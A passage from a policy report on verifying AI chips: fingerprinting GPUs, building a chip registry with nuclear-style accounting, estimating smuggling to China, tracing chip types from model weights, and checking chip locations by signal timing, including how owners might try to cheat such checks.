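Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each chip and seed, they treated eight runs as the registration record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. The closest registered fingerprint belonged to the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they used the better match of two runs, this rose to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 98.5% to 100%.

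This is a promising result for software that needs no change to the chip, but the task was easier than a real inspection. Every chip was already in the registry, so the program only had to pick the nearest of 24 and never had to reject an unregistered chip. A real system needs a cut-off distance beyond which it reports no match, and the 98.8% figure doesn't measure how often an unregistered chip would fall within that distance.

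How time and temperature affect identification is also an open question. Tee and Happel list transport, power cycles, heat and the chip's whole working life among the conditions still to test. The longest stability data come from a different method. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured how long each processing unit on an RTX 5090, a consumer card, took to reach different parts of memory. Over six hours at full load, the pattern stayed almost unchanged, and its correlation with the first measurement remained above 0.9997. But AI chips stay in service for years, and a test under steady load in one machine provides little evidence about how the pattern would hold up after a chip is shipped overseas and installed in a hotter building.

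Alpay and Alpay also report 100% accuracy in telling two chips apart, but the chips were different products, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, with different numbers of processing units. The paper says this result doesn't show that the method can separate two chips of the same model. The method is more convincing as a check on the type of chip. The timings reveal two partitions in the H200's memory and two joined pieces of silicon in the B200's, but no division in an older V100's. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes another test of type, based on small rounding differences in arithmetic. Passing off a slow chip as a fast one would distort any estimate of total computing power, and either test could expose an owner who did this.

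Security against a determined cheat is harder to establish. Tee and Happel warn that an owner might simulate a chip well enough to predict its answers, or run the program faster than expected and use the time saved to hide a longer distance. They developed the program by trial and error, without a detailed understanding of the chip's internals, so they can't yet rule out a shortcut. The registry would also be a target, because anyone who stole its answers could reply without the chip.

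### False matches in a large registry

Imagine a fingerprint test that wrongly matches two different chips once in a million comparisons. Customs officers seize a chip with no papers and compare it with a registry of ten million. Even if the chip isn't in the registry, they should expect:

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10 false matches

If each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match across 10 million records is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000,000, or about 99.995%. The officers would have about ten false matches and no way to choose between them. Reducing the chance of any false match to 1% would require an error rate of about one in a billion.

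A routine check is much easier because the chip first claims an identity, for instance with its device key, and the verifier compares the fingerprint with that one record. A random impostor has a one-in-a-million chance of passing. A smuggler can improve the odds by trying many decoys. With 1,000 missing chips and 1,000 decoys, there are a million possible pairings, so about one would work, and the check would still detect that the other 999 or so chips are missing.

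Running the test again with a new seed reduces errors less than a second independent test would, because two physically similar chips may well resemble each other on both seeds. Two independent tests would cut the error rate from one in a million to one in a trillion.

Rejecting genuine chips could be the bigger practical problem. If a test rejected 1.2% of genuine chips, the share that Tee and Happel's single-run test misidentified, one round of checks on ten million chips would raise 120,000 false alarms. A looser cut-off would reduce false alarms but let more impostors through.

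### The research still missing

Researchers first need to run a fingerprint trial on thousands of chips of the same model. Tee and Happel's 24 chips make only 276 pairs, far too few to measure a one-in-a-million error rate. By a standard statistical rule, a tester needs about three million independent comparisons without a false match to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. About 2,450 chips would provide that many pairs, and showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take about 77,000 chips. The actual number of chips needed is higher in both cases because pairs that share a chip aren't fully independent. The trial should also follow the same chips for several years, through repairs, moves and temperature changes.

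Registration looks practical. With eight runs per seed, as in Tee and Happel's test, measuring enough seeds to use a new one every month for five years would take about 23 minutes per chip. Repeating this at ten temperatures would take nearly four hours, a more serious burden on a factory. Chips already sold would need a visit from a trusted party, since a fingerprint taken by the owner doesn't prove which chip produced it.

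Independent researchers need to test how much it costs to extract a device key from a current AI chip and whether the chip survives. Without those results, a regulator can't judge which adversaries the keys would stop. Possible improvements include deriving the key from the chip's physical variations each time the chip starts, so that no permanent copy exists, and putting the server in a protective enclosure.

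The makers also need a common standard, and they already share parts of one. AMD and Huawei both use DICE, and the H100 uses SPDM, a common format for security messages between devices. Slides from the industry conference Future of Memory and Storage (2025) show how a server can use SPDM to check the certificates of every device inside it. But in a draft on identity certificates from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs, the section on finding a device's keys is still unwritten, and revoking certificates is out of scope. An inspector with chips from four makers would need one way to read their identities, cancel stolen keys and obtain known good firmware values, preferably without asking each maker for permission.

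## Counting chips from factory to data centre

A device key or fingerprint is useful to an inspector only if the inspector can check it against a chip registry, which records each chip's identity, owner and declared location and is updated at every transfer. No government is known to keep one for AI chips. Chipmakers, server builders, customs offices and data-centre owners each hold part of the information, so an investigator tracing a smuggled chip has to ask them one after another.

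### From wafer to scrap

A factory makes dozens of AI chips at a time on a silicon disc called a wafer. After testing, a packaging plant joins each good chip to its memory. This is the natural point to create the first full record of a chip, because it can now run and hold a device key. Before packaging, an auditor can only compare the number of wafers with the number of working chips. A factory could report some working chips as failed and ship them without any record.

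| Stage | Who would write the entry | What it would record | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer | Chip factory | Wafers made, chips passed and failed | Outsiders can't easily check the failures |
| Packaging | Packaging plant and designer | The chip's permanent identity | The designer's records are private |
| Server assembly | Server maker | Which chips are in which board, server and rack | The maker may refuse to name its buyer |
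| Sale and resale | Seller and buyer, separately | New owner and address | Resellers abroad may owe no report |
| Installation | Data-centre operator | Exact site and date | The operator can move chips after an inspection |
| Repair | Repair firm | Identity of the old and new part | A swapped chip can drop off the record |
| Disposal | Recycler and a witness | Identity and proof of destruction | The recycler may destroy something else |

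The buyer and seller should each report every sale to the registry, as in double-entry bookkeeping. If a seller in Singapore reports sending 800 chips and the buyer reports receiving 600, the registry's staff know to investigate that sale.

A case in Shanghai shows how quickly an attempt to trace AI chips can fail today. In November 2026, Bloomberg reporters found the serial number of a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell chips, in a Chinese company's loan documents. They looked the number up in a public warranty database and learned that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built the rack, but Gigabyte declined to say who had bought it. The Straits Times published their account as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*.

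Other hardware at the same site was harder to trace. A second company had declared 32 servers with H200 chips but gave no serial numbers. That company had also received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia in May 2025, listed on the customs form as "storage chassis". But the form's product code was for computing servers, and the price of $264,108 per unit was far too high for a storage chassis.

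Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December that chips leak "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). If he is right, requiring only Nvidia to report its sales would leave at least two transfers unreported before the chips leak.

The smuggler who shipped chips out of a Malaysian data centre after an inspection may not have been the only one. The Information reported in December 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used Blackwell chips from data centres in other countries. According to Bloomberg's summary, *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the servers passed inspection and were then dismantled and shipped to China. The sources were anonymous, and Nvidia called such reports far-fetched. A registry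 entry made at installation would still have looked correct after the servers had gone, so the registry would need repeated checks, either in person or through the location methods covered in a later section.

### The accounting identity

Auditors can test a registry with one equation:

unaccounted chips = opening stock + production + arrivals − departures − retirements − verified inventory

The first five terms come from records and give the number of chips that should be present. The last term is the number that someone has checked. The equation works for a company, a country or the whole world, although for the whole world arrivals and departures are zero.

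Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under American investigation, offers a rough example. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes Bloomberg's finding that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. With no opening stock and no known departures or retirements, the balance is:

0 + 0 + 136,000 − 0 − 0 − 86,000 = 50,000

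A gap like this justifies an investigation but doesn't prove smuggling. The chips could be in transit, in storage or at a site nobody catalogued. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by the company. He also said Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after some inspections were blocked, so the last term in the equation may be incomplete.

Small errors matter because the stock is so large. A 1% error on ten million chips is 100,000 chips, and that many H100s in one cluster could do a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. To notice 750 missing chips, roughly the threshold in the remote-access rule, auditors would have to keep the error below 0.0075%. To notice the draft treaty's 16 chips, they would have to make fewer than two errors per million.

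A balance of zero can hide missing chips if it is calculated from totals alone. If 50,000 chips have disappeared and inspectors have counted 50,000 others twice, the two errors cancel and the balance is still zero. Matching the identity of each chip would expose both errors and give investigators a list of the missing chips. This is the main reason to register individual chips and not just quantities.

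### How nuclear inspectors handle the same problem

The International Atomic Energy Agency uses almost the same equation for uranium and plutonium, and calls the result "material unaccounted for". Its hardest cases are plants that dissolve used reactor fuel to extract the plutonium. A large plant can process 800 tonnes of fuel a year and recover about 8 tonnes of plutonium, so a 1% measurement error amounts to 80 kilograms. The agency can't rule out a bomb once 8 kilograms are missing, and an ordinary measurement error could hide ten times that amount.

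Inspectors therefore supplement the balance with cameras, seals and frequent visits, so that someone who removes material has to defeat several measures at once.

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in solution because they can be counted, like sealed fuel assemblies, instead of measured. A careful count has no measurement error, but it can still be wrong if people make mistakes or lie. Chips are harder to account for in other respects, because thousands of companies own them and can legally resell them, while civilian plutonium stays in a few guarded buildings.

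Nuclear inspectors also have a standard way to decide how many items to check. To have a good chance of finding at least one missing item, they choose a random sample of about:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 registered chips and inspectors accept a 5% chance of failing to notice that any are missing. If 100 chips are missing, checking 295 is enough. If only 16 are missing, inspectors need to check about 1,700. They can therefore detect large thefts by checking a small share of the chips, provided that they pick the chips themselves and the owner can't move chips or labels ahead of them.

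The equation also depends on an accurate opening stock. North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material in 1992, and inspectors' samples did not match the history it described. A chip registry would also start from an unreliable count, because millions of chips are already in use and some are held by people who should not have them.

### How many chips are already missing

The most detailed public estimate of AI chip smuggling into China comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

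Epoch AI built two estimates and combined them. The first starts from chips leaving legal supply chains:

1. The researchers collected public allegations from 2024 and 2025, mostly indictments and press investigations. These add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents.
2. They reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China.
3. They increased it to allow for smuggling that nobody had noticed. Their median assumption is that about a quarter of diversion comes to light.

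For the second estimate, the researchers multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the chips each one sold, then added a margin for buyers who arranged their own imports. For 2024 they assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, with annual sales of about 200 to 12,000 chips per seller.

The supply-chain method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the black-market method about 700,000. The rough agreement is mildly encouraging, but both estimates rest on thin evidence. Two cases, Megaspeed and a group of employees at the server maker Supermicro, account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total. Epoch AI's range for Megaspeed starts at zero. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of servers went to a front company but explicitly claim only that $510 million worth reached China.

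The detection rate matters even more. If investigators have found 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total is a million at a 10% detection rate and 125,000 at 80%. Epoch AI considers both rates plausible. It based its central guess partly on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud, but no one knows whether chip smuggling resembles either. Epoch AI also acknowledges that averaging the two methods narrows the final range, so the low end of 290,000 is less certain than it looks.

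Other estimates overlap with this one. CNAS estimated 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk built on that work and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, or 378,000 physical chips, for 2024 and 2025 together. The "more than 450,000" chips that Tavenner cites probably come from the H100-equivalent figure. Epoch AI also used part of the CNAS method, so the three estimates are not independent. American officials gave a far lower figure, about 25,000 restricted chips in mid-2025, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025).

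Trade records show how restricted chips reach China more clearly than how many get there. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records, South-East Asian trade data and company registers. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, often as part of much larger contracts.

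The universities paid about $30,000 per chip. At that price, the 50 shipments held around 450 chips, about a thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate in physical chips. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the traffic, because it counted only chips named in documents. Its findings are strong evidence that smuggling happens along these routes, but they aren't enough to determine whether the total is 25,000 chips or a million.

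A registry meant to find clusters of AI chips might need to include the network switches that connect them. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that a Peking University medical centre bought a controlled Nvidia network switch together with a Huawei server and Dell storage. A registry that covered only processors would not record the purchase of that switch.

An Nvidia spokesperson called smuggling a "nonfactor" and put diversion in recent court cases at "less than one half of one percent", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. The company also said tens of millions of its chips are in service in approved countries. Half a percent of 20 million is 100,000 chips, which is a significant number if they end up in a few large clusters.

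The figure is also closer to Epoch AI's 3% than it sounds. Court cases include only smuggling that someone detected, and if that is a quarter of the total, half a percent becomes 2%. The comparison is loose, because Nvidia's share refers to its own products and Epoch AI's to all AI computing power. Huang was more cautious in December. According to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, he told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but insisted that Nvidia had complied with the law.

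### Chips that show up on the internet

Missing chips can sometimes be found through their monitoring data. Many data centres run an Nvidia program called DCGM Exporter, which reports each chip's model, unique identifier, temperature and workload to the operator. Some operators leave the program open to the internet without a password.

The Israeli security company Lava scanned for these open servers four times between March and May 2026. It found more than 2,000, with over 12,000 Nvidia chips, belonging to nearly 300 organisations, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026). In October Lava said that 32 of the chips were B300s at internet addresses in China, where Nvidia can't legally sell them without a licence. Other reports traced the addresses to the state-owned carrier China Telecom.

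The Vanguard USA quotes Lava's warning that an address "is not definitive", because an operator can route traffic through China while the hardware sits elsewhere. Lava also said that it had not established any violation of export law. The chips may not belong to China Telecom, since a carrier's customers use its addresses too. Nvidia didn't deny the finding.

The totals are also uncertain. Lava counted 1,967 chips in China in its first disclosure and 4,724 in its second, two weeks later. The later number may come from a different scan or a different way of assigning addresses. Many of the chips were consumer graphics cards, including 1,156 of the restricted RTX 4090 model.

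The scan is a weak way to count chips because it finds only operators who made a mistake, which they can fix in minutes now that Lava has published its results. The 32 B300s it found would fill just four servers. But the program also reveals each chip's identifier. If a registry had recorded those identifiers at the factory, an investigator could look up all 32 chips and ask their first buyers what happened to them. Owners can alter the identifiers, so a match would be a lead rather than proof.

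### Traces of chips in finished models

A more surprising method is to look for evidence in the AI models themselves. On 12 November 2026, the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue published an analysis of six models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. He concluded that the developers had used Blackwell chips to create all six.

The method relies on how software sets a model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that make it up, before training begins. The software calculates random-looking initial values from a number called the seed and divides this work among the chip's processing units. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives a simplified example from DePue. If 48 workers share the job, the first fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but if there are 40, the same values go into positions 1, 41 and 81.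 Anyone who can recover both the seed and the spacing can therefore work out how many processing units the chip had.

Nvidia's older Hopper chips have 132 active units, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. Training changes most of the weights, but some keep their initial values, such as those for symbols that never appeared in the training data. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that reproduced these values, then tested the best candidates on weights he had left out of the search.

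DePue also repeated the calculation on real chips. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights bit for bit. An H100 did not reproduce those rows, but it reproduced the surviving values in DeepSeek's older V3 model, which the B300 could not. He tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*.

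The main alternative explanation is AMD's MI300X. It has 304 units, and DePue showed that an operator can switch off enough of them to imitate either Blackwell layout. He could rule this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash because Nvidia and AMD chips round some results differently. Of the 377 surviving values where the two disagree, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. He considers AMD unlikely for the other five models because someone would have had to set up a whole cluster in this odd way.

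DePue's results have been only partly confirmed by others. He says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked them, but he hasn't named those researchers. By mid-November no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, and the public code lacked data for two of the six models. An earlier paper, *SeedPrints* (2025), supports the general principle. It found that a model's starting values leave a measurable trace throughout training, but it did not try to identify chips.

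Even if DePue is right, he has identified only the type of chip that produced the starting values. A developer could have created those values on one machine and trained the model on another. The chips could also have been in Thailand or Malaysia, where Chinese companies have rented capacity. DePue acknowledges this in his report. His estimate that DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwell chips assumes that the same type of chip was used for training. His wider range is 250 to 4,500.

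The method works only on models whose developers publish the weights, and a developer who wants to avoid it probably can, for example by generating the starting values on an ordinary processor. DePue found no trace in the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The method could still fill a gap in public knowledge, since Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no public sign of which chips had trained more than 40% of the models it examined. Investigators could use the weights to choose which companies to question, and a registry with rental records could then show whether those companies had lawful access to the chips.

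### What needs new hardware

Most of a registry is paperwork, but three parts of it need engineering.

Inspectors need to identify stored chips without switching them on, and printed labels are too easy to copy. One solution is a tiny radio tag that draws its power from the reader, as a contactless bank card does. The tag would have to sit inside the chip's package so that anyone removing the tag would destroy it. In 2014 DARPA, the American defence research agency, began a programme called SHIELD to develop tags about a tenth of a millimetre wide for checking electronic parts. For AI chips, researchers would need to test whether a reader works through metal heat sinks and server cases, whether the tag survives years of heat, and how much it costs to transplant a tag.

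The links between chip, board and rack also need protection. Scanning one rack is easier than removing 72 chips, but the rack's serial number stays the same if someone replaces the chips inside. While the machine is running, a controller could compare the chips' attestations with a list that the server maker signed at assembly. When the machine has no power, inspectors would need a seal across the chip and board that visibly breaks if someone separates them.

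Repairs complicate the use of seals to track chips. Suppose ten million chips sit in 1.25 million servers, and technicians open 5% of the servers each year. They would break the seals on 62,500 servers a year, or about 170 a day, nearly all for honest reasons. For a broken seal to mean anything, a registry would need trusted repair firms that replace the seals and report both the old and the new part.

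The third problem is proving that a chip has been destroyed. An owner could shred a worthless board with a copied label, report the chip as retired, and keep it. If owners retire half a million chips a year and 2% of the reports are false, 10,000 working chips disappear from the records each year. A dead chip can't sign a message, so it would have to sign one beforehand and then erase its key. If its circuits still worked, this would be worse than nothing because it would leave a usable chip that no one could trace. For now, the reliable method is for a witness to read the chip's identity and watch the same chip go into the shredder. Researchers could develop a machine that reads the internal tag and crushes the chip in one step.

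### What needs only a law

The rest needs only existing technology, so governments could require it. They could require chipmakers to register every chip, server makers to record which chips go into each machine, and buyers and sellers to report each sale. Customs forms could identify each chip in a shipment, which would make a false description such as "storage chassis" easier to catch. If required to, Gigabyte could answer the question about the Shanghai rack from its own sales records.

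Convergence Analysis, a research group, examined such a scheme for the United States before the 2024 election, in *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*. It concluded that registering chips at the factory would be fairly simple, because Nvidia and AMD held more than 95% of the market. Tracking later sales between two foreign companies would be much harder. American law has no precedent for requiring reports of such sales, and the government would have to threaten to cut off companies that refused. Allies might also object to the United States keeping a list of their computers.

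The group also warned that BIS, which would run the registry, had too little money to enforce it. Matching millions of entries costs little once the software exists, but visiting the owners whose entries don't match is expensive. The Chip Security Act would allow a record of exported chips, but that record would leave out chips inside the United States, so the Commerce Department couldn't use it to calculate a complete balance.

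### Chips already sold and chips out of reach

A new registry could enrol most existing chips through their owners. Large cloud companies already keep inventories and have little reason to hide chips they bought legally. Governments could offer a registration period without penalties, followed by random checks using the sampling formula above. They could also make registration a condition of repairs, warranties and resale through authorised dealers. That condition would put less pressure on smugglers, because Nvidia says it already refuses to repair restricted chips.

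Unregistered chips would take a long time to wear out. Tom's Hardware reports that servers with Nvidia's five-year-old A100 had tripled in price. An unregistered stock of several hundred thousand H100-equivalents would therefore remain important for years, and auditors should include it in the opening balance as a range instead of zero.

Legal exports to China create a different gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the H200 licensing policy could let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million of the chips. The registry would record the name and address of each chip's first buyer, but American officials have little power to audit the chips after arrival, so they would struggle to confirm those details.

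Chips designed and made in China, such as Huawei's Ascend, would not appear in an American registry. The same estimate implies that in 2026 Chinese factories would make fewer than half a million chips comparable to the H200. Analysts can refine such figures using factory capacity and imports of chipmaking equipment, but they would still have no list of individual chips. Unless China ran a compatible registry and let others inspect it, any total for the country would combine a partial count of American chips with an estimate of Chinese ones.

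## Verifying where a chip is

A registry records where an owner says a chip is. An official in another country can test that claim by timing how long the chip takes to answer a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two thousandths of a second can't be far from the sender. This method, delay-based location verification, is the "ping" that the Chip Security Act would accept. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published one of the most detailed public studies of it, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, in 2024.

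### How the timing works

The verifier needs several landmark servers and a chip that holds a device key. A check then has six steps:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a fresh random number and starts its clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops its clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature against the public key in the registry.
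4. The server repeats the exchange many times and keeps the fastest reply. Congestion on the network can only make a reply slower, so the fastest one says the most about distance.
5. Other landmark servers do the same from other places.
6. Each server's fastest time gives a maximum distance, which is a circle on the map. The chip must be inside every circle, so it is somewhere in the area where they overlap.

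The maximum distance follows from one formula:

distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) / 2

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling out and back. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in glass fibre, so each millisecond of round-trip time adds at most 100 km to the chip's possible distance. Radio and laser signals travel through air at close to the full speed of light, 300 km per millisecond, which raises the limit to 150 km.

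Repeating the exchange makes it much more likely that at least one message avoids congestion. If each message has a 1 in 20 chance of avoiding it and the delays are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 messages does is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%.

An owner can exploit the formula's allowance for processing time. If the verifier subtracts 5 milliseconds for signing and the owner finds a way to sign in 3, the owner gains 2 milliseconds, enough to hide 200 km of distance. Subtracting nothing is safer but makes the circle larger. For a slow test such as Tee and Happel's fingerprint, which takes about 2.9 seconds, the verifier has to subtract processing time, and an owner who ran the fingerprint program just 1% faster than expected would gain 29 milliseconds, or 2,900 km.

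A distance-bounding protocol gets around this. Before the clock starts, the chip generates a secret number and sends the verifier a sealed version of it. During the timed step, the chip only combines the secret with the verifier's challenge, which takes almost no time. After the clock stops, it reveals the secret and signs everything. The timed step would have to run inside the chip's protected firmware, because if the server's ordinary processor had access to the secret, the owner could pass it to a computer next to the landmark.

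### A chip declared in Malaysia

Suppose a company declares that a chip is in Johor, the Malaysian state just across the strait from Singapore. A landmark server in Singapore receives a correctly signed reply after 2 milliseconds. If the verifier subtracts nothing for processing, the furthest the chip can be is:

200 km per millisecond × 2 milliseconds / 2 = 200 km

Even if the signal travelled at the full speed of light, the chip could be at most 300 km away. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds through fibre or 13 by radio. The chip is therefore not in mainland China or Hainan.

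The reply is good evidence that the chip hasn't reached China, but it doesn't show that the chip is in Malaysia, the country named on its licence. A 200 km circle around Singapore also covers Singapore itself and the Indonesian island of Batam. A second landmark server in Kuala Lumpur would barely help, because its distances to Johor's main city and to Batam differ by only about 50 km. That changes the reply time by half a millisecond, far less than the ordinary variation in internet delays.

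IAPS treats these as separate problems and thinks the method is ready only for showing that a chip is outside a restricted country. Its example uses real network measurements and a landmark server in Osaka. A signal from a Tokyo data centre took 4.665 milliseconds each way, so the data centre could be at most 933 km from the server, which rules out China. A signal from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds each way, which allows a distance of up to 4,848 km, so the verifier would have to investigate.

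The Tokyo result depends on the assumed signal speed. At the full speed of light, the same timing allows a distance of up to 1,400 km, just far enough to include Shanghai. IAPS tried this stricter assumption on real network timings and suspected that chips whose locations were reported truthfully might fail the check more than half the time.

### Sites near a border

The Polish city of Gdansk is about 100 km from the Russian city of Kaliningrad. If a landmark server in Gdansk receives a chip's reply after 2 milliseconds, the chip could be in either city. To rule out Kaliningrad, the reply would have to arrive in less than 1 millisecond if signals travel at the speed of light in fibre, or less than 0.67 milliseconds if they travel at the full speed of light. This leaves very little time for routers, switches and the chip itself to process the signal.

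Internet cables also rarely follow a straight line. Tokyo and Osaka are about 400 km apart, but signal timing could show only that they were within 933 km of each other, about 2.3 times the actual distance. Hanoi is about 140 km from the Chinese border, and smugglers have used Vietnam as a route. If the same ratio held there, a landmark server in Hanoi could confirm that a data centre was outside China only if it was within about 60 km of the server.

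The ratio can be far worse. IAPS cites an average round trip of 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the 349 milliseconds between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. Nowhere on Earth is more than about 20,000 km from a given server, so any reply that takes longer than 200 milliseconds could have come from anywhere.

Putting a landmark server inside the data centre would solve the distance problem, but the operator could tamper with the server and make it report false times. According to IAPS, a 2021 experiment showed that an attacker who controlled a third of the landmark servers could shift a device's apparent position by about 700 km. Landmark servers near a border with China or Russia would be the most useful and the easiest for those governments to reach.

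### How an owner could cheat

An owner can always make a reply slower. If the company in Johor adds 10 milliseconds to its 2-millisecond reply, the circle grows from 200 km to 1,200 km. Added delay can't make the circle smaller, so a smuggler with a chip in Shanghai can't use it to prove that the chip is in Malaysia. IAPS therefore recommends a hard time limit. A chip that takes longer to reply hasn't passed, because the verifier can't rule out a restricted country. An honest owner with a poor connection would also fail, and would need a better one or a visit.

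Systems that estimate a single most likely position are easier to fool, because an owner can delay replies to only some landmark servers. In a 2010 study that IAPS describes, attacks that slowed replies moved the estimated position by up to 1,000 km and had a 74% chance of going unnoticed. A verifier avoids this problem by only working out where the chip can't be.

IAPS also suggests watching for sudden changes in response time. If a chip has responded in 3 milliseconds for a year and then takes 12, someone may have moved it. This could help near borders, where the maximum distance alone can't show which country the chip is in. But an owner who planned ahead could add 10 milliseconds of delay from the first day, move the chip up to 1,000 km further away, and then remove the extra delay. To prevent this, a trusted person would have to take the first measurement on site.

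Speeding up a reply is harder. A private fibre line avoids the congestion of the public internet, and IAPS estimates that one between Kaliningrad and Gdansk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. It would fool a verifier who had allowed for normal internet delays, but not one who used the limit of 100 km per millisecond, because light is no faster in a private cable. Microwave links and newer hollow-core fibre carry signals at close to the full speed of light, and a determined government could use them. A limit of 150 km per millisecond covers both, but more chips would then fail the check despite being where their owners say they are.

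All of this assumes that only the real chip can sign the reply. If the owner has copied its key, a cheap computer in Johor can answer in 2 milliseconds while the chip works in Shanghai, and the timing will look right. Without the key, the computer would have to forward each challenge to Shanghai and wait at least 38 milliseconds for the answer.

IAPS expects the method to deter companies that fear being caught, and probably also front companies that would spend money on cheating if they could keep it secret. A government that doesn't care about being caught could get around it, but would have to maintain the deception for every chip and would sometimes make mistakes.

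### Chips that cannot answer

An idle chip can still reply if it has power and a network connection, but not while it is packed in a box. If manufacturers ship six million chips a year and each spends two months in containers and warehouses before anyone switches it on, a million chips are silent at any moment for innocent reasons. Avellar (2026) also warns that timing offers limited visibility during shipping and storage, in a newer guide from IAPS, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

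This gap matters because smugglers often divert chips before anyone installs them. A registry would need an expected start date for each shipment, so that any chip that hadn't responded by then would prompt a call to the buyer. It would also need a limit on how long an installed chip could go without responding. Otherwise, an owner could report a chip as broken and ship it to China without the verifier following up.

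Some working clusters have no internet connection because their owners handle military, medical or financial data. An inspector could bring a portable landmark server and plug it into the local network. A reply within a hundredth of a millisecond must come from within about a kilometre, so the timing would show that the operator isn't relaying the challenges to chips in another city. The inspector could then check thousands of chips without opening a server. These checks would need the distance-bounding method, because an ordinary signature takes far too long.

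Between inspections, a disconnected chip could keep a signed count of its operating hours in memory that the owner can't reset. The count wouldn't show where it had been, but if the chip had run for 4,000 hours since the last inspection and the owner could account for only 1,000, the inspector would know to ask about the other 3,000.

### Satellites, trackers, cameras and visits

Satellite positioning is much more precise than timing over the internet, but the chip has to receive satellite signals and report its position. The signals often don't reach the inside of a data centre, and civilian ones are unencrypted, so a nearby transmitter can imitate them. One research team built equipment to do this for about $200. In 2013, researchers from the University of Texas used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting the attack. Receivers that resist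 such attacks exist, but IAPS says they usually need extra antennas or sensors that are unlikely to fit on an AI chip.

The table compares the main options, using IAPS's figures for precision and for the cost of an attack.

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | Position to within about 3 to 100 metres | Poor reception indoors, and about $200 to fake |
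| Phone masts and Wi-Fi | Position to within about 50 to 500 metres in cities | Usually needs an antenna, and under $120 to fake |
| Tracker in a shipment | Where the crate or server went | Someone can find it and leave it behind |
| Timed replies | A region about 10 to 1,000 km across | Needs power, a network and a secure key |
| Live video | What the camera shows | The operator can stage or fake the scene |
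| On-site inspection | Which chips are there that day | Expensive, and the chips can leave afterwards |

A hidden tracker is most useful before installation, when the chip itself sends no signal. Once someone has unpacked the servers, the tracker may only show where the packaging is.

Avellar considers video the cheaper alternative to a visit but warns that an operator could use AI to generate a false feed. An auditor can make this harder by directing the camera, for instance by asking the operator to walk to a particular rack and read out a serial number. The auditor could also have that rack's chips sign a fresh challenge during the call, which would link the video to the registry.

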